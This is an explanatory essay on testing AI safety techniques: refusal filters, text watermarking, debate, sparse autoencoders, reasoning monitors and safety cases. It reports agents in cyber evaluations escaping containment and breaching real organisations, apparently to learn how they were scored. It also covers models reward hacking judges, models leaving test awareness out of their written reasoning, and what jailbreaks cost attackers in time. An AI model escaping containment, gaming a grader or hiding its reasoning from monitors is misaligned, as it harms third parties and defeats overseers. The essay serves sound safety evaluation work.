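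A randomised comparison avoids that problem by assigning the filter at random and comparing the groups with and without it over the same period. The company can randomise either messages or accounts. If it randomises messages, a user who gets a refusal can resend the same message and will soon reach the model without the filter, so the filter will seem less protective and less annoying than it would be in full use. Randomising accounts largely prevents this, but the trial then needs more messages for the same precision, because one person's messages tend to be alike.

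### Twenty million Gemini responses

Google DeepMind ran a large randomised trial of SynthID-Text, a watermark that lets a detector recognise a model's text by a hidden statistical pattern. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the watermark and the trial.

A language model picks each new token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. SynthID-Text changes how the model makes that choice:

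1. It combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to give every possible next token a set of scores, each 0 or 1.
2. It draws several candidates according to the model's usual probabilities.
3. The candidates compete in pairs. The one with the higher first score wins each pair, and a tie is settled at random. The winners compete on the second score, and so on until one token remains.

Averaged over the random scores, each token is exactly as likely to win as it was without the watermark. But the chosen tokens tend to have high scores, so anyone with the key can detect the watermark by averaging the scores in a text, without running the model. For a text of *T* tokens with *m* scores each, the average is

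score = (sum of all the 0s and 1s) / (*mT*).

Ordinary text should average about 0.5. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 scores per token, which gives 6,000 scores for 200 tokens. Ordinary text of that length should average between 0.487 and 0.513 about 95% of the time, and a higher average suggests a watermark. Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because chance affects the average less. When the model is nearly certain of the next word, as in a well-known quotation, the candidates are almost all the same, so the watermark is weak.

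For the trial, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to a model without it. Users could give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. (The article defines both rates as shares of all the ratings, in which case the two differences should be equal. Rounding may explain the mismatch, which is too small to matter.)

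The trial's precision depends on the number of ratings, which the article doesn't give. Assuming 80% of ratings were positive, the trial could measure the difference to within about 0.35 percentage points if users rated one response in 100, or about 1.1 points if they rated one in 1,000. Either would be good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably spoil individual answers. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, raters who saw marked and unmarked answers side by side also had no significant preference.

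Ratings of single answers can miss drawbacks, though. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this version of SynthID-Text makes a model's answers to the same prompt less varied. Someone who asks for ten different birthday poems might notice, but the problem wouldn't show up in a thumbs-up on one poem. The result also doesn't cover every watermark, since SynthID-Text has another setting that makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text.

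The live trial didn't measure detection, which the researchers tested separately on three smaller models. They set the detector to mistakenly flag 1% of human-written answers, and SynthID-Text did better than the rival watermarks they tried. But at that setting, a teacher who relied on the detector to check 1,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about ten students.

The trial also didn't show how often people who wanted to remove the watermark could do so. Dathathri and colleagues say that editing or paraphrasing weakens the watermark, and that people can remove it or forge it on text the model didn't write. Thumbs-up ratings can't measure these weaknesses, however many responses are included.

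### Marking becomes a legal duty

After the trial, Google put the watermark into Gemini. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026).

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission announced the final version in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026) and reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section for developers.

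According to ChannelNews' *AI Act*, the code calls for at least two kinds of mark. One is digitally signed information attached to the file, which is detailed and hard to forge but can disappear when somebody takes a screenshot. The other is a watermark in the content itself, which is harder to remove but carries less information. Text copied from a chat window has no file to hold the signed information, so it depends on the watermark.

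The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The SynthID-Text trial mostly tested whether marking makes the writing worse. That question still comes up. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that experts rejected claims that marking harms quality in August, as Anthropic explained how it would mark Claude's text. But to judge robustness, a regulator needs tests in which people try to remove the mark. Marking also works only if developers cooperate. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners, but nobody can force a watermark on people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

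### "Not statistically significant"

Refusals are easier to count than removed watermarks. In early 2025, Anthropic tested a version of its Constitutional Classifiers covering chemical weapons on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro users. Anthropic found that the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which it described as not statistically significant.

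"Not significant" means that a filter with no effect would produce a gap at least this large more than 5% of the time, not that the filter had no effect. Suppose refusals rose from 1% to 1.38%. If these are treated as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the rise runs from just below zero to 0.8 points. A true rise of 0.7 points would fit the data as well as one of 0.06 points. If the filter did add 0.38 points, the result would still be non-significant in 58% of tests this size.

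A simpler reason to think the increase was real is that a filter can only add refusals. If Anthropic applied the filter to the same answers that the unfiltered model gave, then the filter caused all 19 extra refusals and no significance test is needed. If the model wrote new answers for each version, some outcomes would have changed by chance in both directions. Even then, a net change of 19 would be significant in a conversation-by-conversation comparison unless more than about 90 outcomes changed. Anthropic's published error bars treat each refusal rate separately, so they don't account for how individual conversations changed.

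A company should ask whether the increase is small enough. The chemistry filter is allowed to refuse at most one extra harmless request in 200, or 0.5 percentage points. To show that the filter stays within this limit, the company needs the whole interval to lie below 0.5, and an interval that reaches 0.8 doesn't. If the true increase were 0.38 points, the company would need about 128,000 conversations per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the filter stays within the limit. A popular chatbot could readily supply that many, although it is a large sample for a test.

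An average refusal rate can also hide a large effect on a small group of users. Anthropic says the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. If chemistry made up 2% of conversations and all the extra refusals fell there, the filter would refuse 19% of chemistry conversations while barely affecting other users. That would matter to a company that sells its chatbot to schools.

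### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic's later system ran as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic calls substantially lower than the earlier 0.38%.

The first figure is an increase in refused conversations, while the second is the share of single queries that the filter flagged. If each message in a conversation had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, a conversation with eight messages would have a 0.4% chance of at least one flag. Flags probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower the real figure, but the change of unit could still account for some of the improvement. However, the 0.05% includes real attacks and requests that the model would have refused anyway, so the filter's additional refusals of honest users must be below 0.05% of queries.

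Anthropic also published production figures for the four systems it had put through red-team trials, which makes for a fairer comparison.

| System | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost, with the original as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two such filters in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5 |

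By this comparison, the final system cut refusals by about a third, whereas going from 0.38% to 0.05% would be a cut of 87%. It refuses more than either of the two systems before it. Its clearest advantage in daily use is that it needs less compute, which Anthropic could measure properly only on real traffic. A check that uses very little compute runs on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. The total therefore depends on how much real traffic looks suspicious, which was about 5.5% in the shadow deployment. With a test set full of jailbreaks, far more exchanges would have gone to that filter.

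Anthropic's chart of these refusal rates covers only the first week after each system's deployment, which is too short to show drift. A figure for the same filter six months later would be more useful and wouldn't be hard to produce.

### Containment that nobody had tested

In 2026, developers got unplanned field evidence about another safety technique, containment. They rely on it when they test an AI agent's hacking skills, isolating the agent so that it can attack only practice targets. For years, people published and debated test results on the assumption that containment worked.

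Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The evaluation had therefore failed to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

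OpenAI's monitoring was also slow. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

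One breach refutes the claim that agents can't reach outside systems, but the incidents don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of evaluations that ran without a breach, and only breaches that somebody noticed are recorded. The 1,200 agents were also communicating with each other, so the whole evaluation is closer to one trial than to 1,200.

Both companies stopped some of their work while they made changes. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and strengthened the controls on internal work with its newest model. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Despite these changes, on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable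 models until it was confident that it had better safeguards.

Developers could test containment like any other safeguard. Before an evaluation, a harmless program could try to contact a company-owned server outside the test environment, which would catch many configuration mistakes. But this test is static, while an agent searching for a way out can adapt its attack. A stronger test would put skilled people in the agent's position, give them its tools, and pay them to get out. A separate team should watch the outgoing traffic so that the company can detect a breach before the victim reports it.

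## Why a sound technique can fail its test

A test that finds no difference is harder to interpret than a breach, which shows beyond doubt that containment failed. If the test is flawed, a good technique can produce the same numbers as a useless one. The table lists six ways this can happen and the sign of each.

| Problem | How it hides a good technique | The sign |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | Chance variation is larger than the gain | The confidence interval includes gains that would be worth having |
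| A noisy grader | False alarms swamp the difference, as when a 90% reduction looked like 23% | People who recheck a sample of the grades often disagree with them |
| A weak implementation | The testers built or tuned the technique badly | Logs show that it rarely did its job, or a better version succeeds |
| A task that is too easy or too hard | There is no room to improve, or nothing would help | The comparator scores near the maximum, or strong help leaves scores near guessing |
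| The wrong use case | A simpler tool suits the tested job better | The winning tool needs something that users won't have in the intended job |
| A prototype's cost | People assume that every version will cost as much as the first | Most of the cost comes from a part that developers could replace |

A sound technique can fail its test because the version tested was an early prototype. The first prototype of Anthropic's filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, but a later version flagged only 0.05% of queries. Not every prototype improves this much, so a developer who promises that a later version will have fewer drawbacks should name the part that will change.

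### Two null results for debate

Debate has had a longer series of conflicting tests than most safety techniques. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a less informed judge decides which is right. The premise is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If so, training AIs to win debates should make them more truthful.

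The first tests used human debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each writer supported their argument with short quotes. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer.

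On about half of the questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes added, and 71.7% with both quotes and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Adding the quotes raised accuracy by about five points, so the test could detect a benefit of that size. But the writers had chosen those quotes to support their arguments, so judges who saw the quotes without the arguments were still getting part of what a debate provides.

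Those arguments didn't respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments, kept the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% after reading both rounds, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers concluded that debate doesn't help with reading comprehension but left open whether it might help elsewhere, for instance on highly technical tasks.

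### Positive and mixed results

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) withheld the story from the judges, who saw only the passages that the debaters chose to quote. Most of the participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), and its 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 percentage points.

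When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. This null result has several of the signs in the table. It came from only 87 debates and 76 consultancies. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 10, so the test couldn't rule out a gain as large as the one with human debaters. GPT-4 also debated badly. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of its quotations repeated earlier ones, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at lying as a consultant. Judges did better when it defended the wrong answer, which made consultancy unusually hard to beat.

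Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results with AI debaters on questions from the same collection. The debaters used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument. Another model picked the most persuasive draft, and a tool marked the quotes that really appeared in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The earlier GPT-4 result was therefore probably due more to weak debaters than to a flaw in debate as a technique.

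Judges who can't see the story may benefit from debate simply because it brings them quotes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with nine tasks, some of which hid nothing from the judge. Where there was a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest model, though all of them did better still when they could read the article. On text tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, the results were mixed:

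- GPT-3.5 did better with debate than when it answered alone (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse, perhaps because it couldn't follow the arguments.
- Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, but it was the same model as the debaters, so they had little to teach it.

Only the first two are fair tests of whether debate helps a weaker judge, and they suggest a small benefit or none.

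Debate did beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably easy to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate's lead shrank against a stronger baseline in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). On easier questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 73.5% with a single consultant, and 82.2% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 56.7% and 62.0%. Most of debate's lead over the single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides.

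### Debate in 2025 and 2026

The early studies used questions on which judges had no opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have opinions. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy slightly lowered it. When models imitating people with various backgrounds and beliefs judged the debates, their accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

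In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates about unfamiliar science and technology. Model judges mostly showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Both models started out far more accurate than the people, so they had much less room to improve.

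The human result is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If the debates had only made everyone abandon their first answer and toss a coin, about 46 would have been right, a gain of 8 that is over half of the actual gain of 15. The consultancy group started at 51%, so it couldn't have gained in this way. Accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and Carro and colleagues say this shows that the benefit carried over, but they report a p-value of 1.0 for the rise, so it is no evidence of a benefit.

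*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most useful study for understanding null results. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Debate improved this score over consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairings of models and made no significant difference for the other two.

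Elasky and colleagues found that in the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so it had nothing useful to add. The judges also did less checking of their own. One had verified the solution in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts sampled from consultancies, but in only 16% to 31% of those from debates, where it mostly summarised the critic's claims. Because they tested only five pairings, the researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis. Before paying for a larger trial, however, a developer could check whether the critic is better than the judge at this task and whether the judge still verifies solutions during debates.

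Most of these studies tested whether a debate helps a judge with a single question. The original proposal was to train AIs on the judge's decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did this with mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The smaller fall may matter more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

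This result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A team that stopped there could have published a convincing null result. The paper also suggests why the critic learned to exploit the judge in a similar study by Wells and colleagues. Their model could already solve most of the problems, and they had to weaken it by shortening its reasoning.

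| Study | Judge | Debaters | What the judge could see | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | People | The story, for 90 seconds | 1 | No gain over quotes alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People | The story, for up to 5 minutes | 2 | 72.2%, against 74.8% with quotes alone |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Quotes only | 2.7 on average | 84%, against 74% with consultancy |
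| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | Quotes only | 3.8 on average | 78%, against 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotes only | 3 | 88%, against 78% with consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Four models | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Everything, on six of nine tasks | 3 | Mixed against answering alone |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | The debate only | 3 | 57.6%, against 41.3% before the debate |
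| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker models | Stronger models | The problem and solution | 2 | Gains over consultancy in three of five pairings |

The number of debate rounds seems to matter least. Khan and colleagues, the 2024 Kenton study and the self-play study all found that extra rounds made no clear difference to accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first message provided the whole benefit, so a single critique may be enough and would take much less compute. In the 2026 training study, however, an extra round made up for using a weaker judge. The debaters' skill matters more than the number of rounds, as does how much they know that the judge doesn't.

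The two 2022 studies may still be right about what they tested, despite the later successes. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help people who have the story in front of them, little time and a set of well-chosen quotes. The later studies of reading comprehension withheld the story and mostly compared debate with a misleading adviser. Concluding from the 2022 results that debate doesn't work would have been a mistake, and Parrish and colleagues explicitly warn in the one-turn paper that their result isn't strong evidence against debate in general.

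### Sparse autoencoders and the job they suit

Sparse autoencoders have had a similar dispute, mostly about the use case. A model's activations for each token form a list of thousands of numbers that people can't interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list *x* as a sum of a few features:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the sum and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any token. Researchers try to name each feature by reading the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to legal language and another to flattery.

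In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team had tested whether detectors built from autoencoder features could recognise harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were missing from the training examples. A linear probe trained on labelled examples did almost perfectly, while the autoencoder detectors did worse on the unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so poor training data can't be the whole explanation. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

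In a position paper that June, Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting or changing known ones. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to know what to look for. An investigator who suspects that a model has a hidden fault, but doesn't know what it is, can't train a probe for it. In that case, the alternative to a sparse autoencoder is any other method that could suggest what the fault is, such as long conversations with the model.

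Auditing games come close to testing this. In Anthropic's March 2025 game, some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also used other methods, so the result doesn't isolate the autoencoders' contribution. AuditBench compared tools more directly, and autoencoders never helped its investigating agent as much as the three best tools did.

The reply is right that DeepMind's test doesn't settle whether sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery, but the best evidence since then is also unimpressive. DeepMind's decision seems reasonable for a team with limited time. Others may still have reason to use sparse autoencoders, because AuditBench's agents sometimes failed to use good evidence from their tools, and a skilled person might do better.

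### Is written reasoning useless for oversight?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reveals what led to the answer. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Some readers concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning was pointless.

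METR replied in August 2025 that the task was too easy to support that conclusion. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough that models had to work through them in writing, the written reasoning almost always showed that the models were using them. Even when a model didn't acknowledge using a hint, a second model that read the reasoning could usually detect it. Planning a cyberattack is more like following a complicated hint than a simple one, so METR's test is more relevant to serious harm. But it doesn't cover bad decisions simple enough to make without written reasoning, and models may learn to do harder things without writing them down.

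Later reports fit this division fairly well. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitors caught more misbehaviour when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, and could form a view of what the agents were trying to do. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 didn't always mention its awareness of being tested. Recognising a test may take very little reasoning, so one would expect models to leave the thought unwritten.

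### Making a null result informative

Before running a test, testers should decide the smallest effect worth having. Suppose a developer uses a judge to label answers for training, each wrong label costs £2 to correct later, and adding a debate costs 10p per label. Debate pays for itself only if it prevents at least one wrong label in every 20 labels, so the smallest gain in accuracy worth having is 5 percentage points.

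An equivalence test can show that any difference is too small to matter. The usual version calculates a 90% interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies between −5 and +5 points. A developer who only wants to know whether to drop the technique can just check whether the upper end is below +5. For GPT-4's debates against its consultancies, the interval runs from about −13 to +8, so the test can't justify dropping debate. If judges were right 79% of the time with both methods, the developer would need about 820 judgments per method for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gain, but the study had only 87 and 76.

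One of the null results from Elasky and colleagues is much more informative. When two gpt-oss models were paired, debate raised the judge's score by 1.4 points (p = 0.23), which implies an upper limit of roughly 4 points on the gain. If the smallest worthwhile gain is 5 points, a developer could reasonably reject debate for this pairing, but the result doesn't justify rejecting it for the others.

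A positive control is something already known to work, which testers include to check that the test can detect a real effect. The quotes served this purpose in the one-turn debate study. The control's effect should be about as large as the one expected from the technique. In the study by Khan and colleagues, letting a model judge read the whole story raised its accuracy from 48% to 92.5%. This shows that there was plenty of room for improvement, but a test could detect a 44-point gain and still miss a 5-point one. For a new filter, testers could include a simple block list known to stop about as many harmful answers as they hope the filter will.

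Testers also need to check that the technique operated during the test. A guardrail may never have received the request it was meant to block, or an investigator may never have opened the tool it was given. Such a result is little evidence of how well the technique works when people use it properly, but it may be good evidence of whether they will. Testers should therefore report the effect across all trials as well as the effect in trials where the technique ran as intended. The second effect can mislead, because the trials where a judge checked a critic's claims, for example, may also have been the easy ones.

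## Turning test results into a safety argument

The first red-team trial of Anthropic's filters found no universal jailbreak in about 3,000 hours, which rules out discovery rates above about one per 1,000 hours. An official deciding whether a product is safe enough wants to know how much harm people will do with it, which a limit on discovery rates doesn't measure. If ten people a year, each as skilled as the red team, spent 400 hours looking, the limit would still allow about four universal jailbreaks a year. How much harm followed would depend on things that no red team measures, such as how much the answers help an attacker, whether the attacker would have succeeded without them, and how much damage a successful attack does.

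A safety case is meant to connect test results to the harm they are supposed to address. The method comes from industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, which are statements that can be true or false; evidence, such as a test result, which establishes a fact; and arguments, which are the reasoning that links the evidence to the claims.

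For the chemistry filter, the company might claim that novices can't use the chatbot to make a nerve agent, and cite as evidence that a red team failed to get past the filter. The company then has to explain why the red team's failure means that novices will fail too. It must assume that the red team was at least as capable as the novices, that the filter it tested is the one in use, and that nobody will publish a better attack after the test. Once the company writes these assumptions down, a critic can dispute them one at a time.

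### AISI's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a procedure for developers.

| Step | What the developer produces | For the chemistry filter |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirements | A list of what the safeguards must prevent, by whom, and under what assumptions | "Outsiders without chemistry training must not get usable answers to the forbidden questions" |
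| Set out a safeguards plan | A description of what stops people misusing the system, what keeps some people out of it, and what keeps both working over time | The filter, identity checks on new accounts, and a schedule for fixing weaknesses |
| Document the evidence | Results from red teams, static tests and automated attacks, with outsiders either gathering the evidence or checking it | A red-team report and the refusal rate on real traffic |
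| Plan regular reassessment | A commitment to test again as new jailbreaks appear | A new red-team trial every three months |
| Decide whether all this is enough | A written justification, which outsiders review and the developer ideally publishes with sensitive parts removed | The safety case |

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template for developers to fill in. The plan doesn't cover theft of the model, which would make the filter irrelevant.

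The fifth step is the hardest, because the developer needs a standard for what counts as enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the remaining problem as choosing a measure of how well safeguards work and setting a threshold on it for a given level of risk. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, likewise finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective.

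### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose one such standard. They imagine a developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who works on the attempt for more than two weeks. The developer takes these steps:

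1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order they like. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). The result is a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour of evading the safeguards.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the main test, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks, but they learn when they would have lost one. A separate team works out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.
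4. The developer combines the curves into one trend and uses it to estimate the extra harm per year that the model would cause.
5. If the estimate exceeds a threshold *T*, the developer doesn't release the model. After release, testing continues, and the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast approaches *T*.

Step 4 uses what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage per success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time *t* that attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after that time. The expected harm per year is

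*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* with no AI model available and again with the guarded one, and the uplift is the difference. (The paper's formula for the case with no AI model uses the unguarded model's *p*, apparently a misprint.)

Safeguards enter the calculation only as lost time. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests a week, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) weeks. Then

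*p*(guarded, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks) = *p*(unguarded, after *r*/*Q* weeks).

An attacker facing the safeguards therefore gets just as far as before, but later, and some give up first.

### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten novices a year attempt an attack, and a successful attack causes $1 billion of damage. Each novice makes ten requests in a 40-hour week. The red team needed 5 hours of jailbreaking per request. It would also have lost an account every four requests, and replacing one takes 12 hours, which adds 3 hours per request. Ten requests therefore take an extra 80 hours, so a week's progress takes three weeks.

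| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success with no AI | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| 36 weeks | 10% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.26% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Expected damage per year | | $26 million | $410 million | $80 million |

Someone who spends 12 weeks on the guarded model gets as far as someone who spends 4 weeks on the unguarded one, so each success rate in the last column is the unguarded rate from the row above. (The 4-week group makes less than two weeks' progress, which in this example means no chance of success.) The model adds $384 million of expected damage a year without safeguards and $54 million with them. The threshold is $100 million, so the developer can release the model only with its safeguards.

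The next table changes one input at a time, assuming that the chance of success rises in a straight line between the rows above.

| Change | Extra expected damage per year |
|---|---|
| None | $54 million |
| Two attackers in ten last 36 weeks instead of one, and five last 4 weeks | $84 million |
| Twice as many attempts, or twice the damage per success | $108 million |
| Evasion takes 4 hours per request instead of 8 | $122 million |
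| Each attacker needs 80 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and then no more time | $282 million |
| Somebody posts a universal jailbreak online | $384 million |
| A hundred attempts a year instead of ten | $540 million |

In the table, doubling or halving evasion time changes the answer slightly more than doing the same to the number of attempts. But a developer can measure evasion time at least roughly, while nobody knows whether ten or a hundred people a year would attempt such an attack. In practice, uncertainty about the number of attempts therefore affects the answer most.

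It also matters a great deal whether attackers have to evade the safeguard once or for every request. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 80 hours, an attacker who is willing to work for 36 weeks loses only two weeks. In this example, the extra damage would fall below the threshold only if each attacker needed about 500 hours to find the jailbreak. People who found one in Anthropic's later tests reported spending 27 hours on average.

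### How long the developer has to react

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Attackers still need time to use it, so the risk rises gradually. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month is in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary. It would be much too long for an attack that takes a few days.

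The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. That seems optimistic, because a post that spreads the jailbreak would also alert potential attackers to the opportunity.

### Weak points of the argument

The estimates of *a* and *D* come from experts, and there are few or no past attacks to check them against. However, neither estimate affects the percentage of the extra damage that the safeguards prevent, which in the example is 86% whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. A developer can defend that percentage much more easily than the $54 million, but needs the dollar figure to show that the risk is below a threshold.

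Red-teamers may also differ from real attackers. Clymer and colleagues want them to be more skilled than novices, to be well paid for success and to hold no shares in the company, so that the test is more likely to underestimate evasion time than overestimate it. The developer in their example also gives red-teamers money to buy jailbreaks on the black market. But red-teamers can't steal identities to open new accounts, so experts have to guess how much time that would save. The uplift model also treats attempts as independent, which is false once attackers share a method. The calculation excludes trained chemists because the safety case claims separately that novices are the only people the AI could help enough to matter.

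Several pieces of evidence can share one flaw. Suppose two tests each have a 10% chance of passing a bad filter. If their errors are independent, a bad filter passes both only 1% of the time. Now suppose both tests use the same grader, and half of each test's 10% comes from the chance that this grader can't recognise the harmful answers. A bad filter then passes both tests about 5% of the time, so the second test adds much less evidence than an independent one would.

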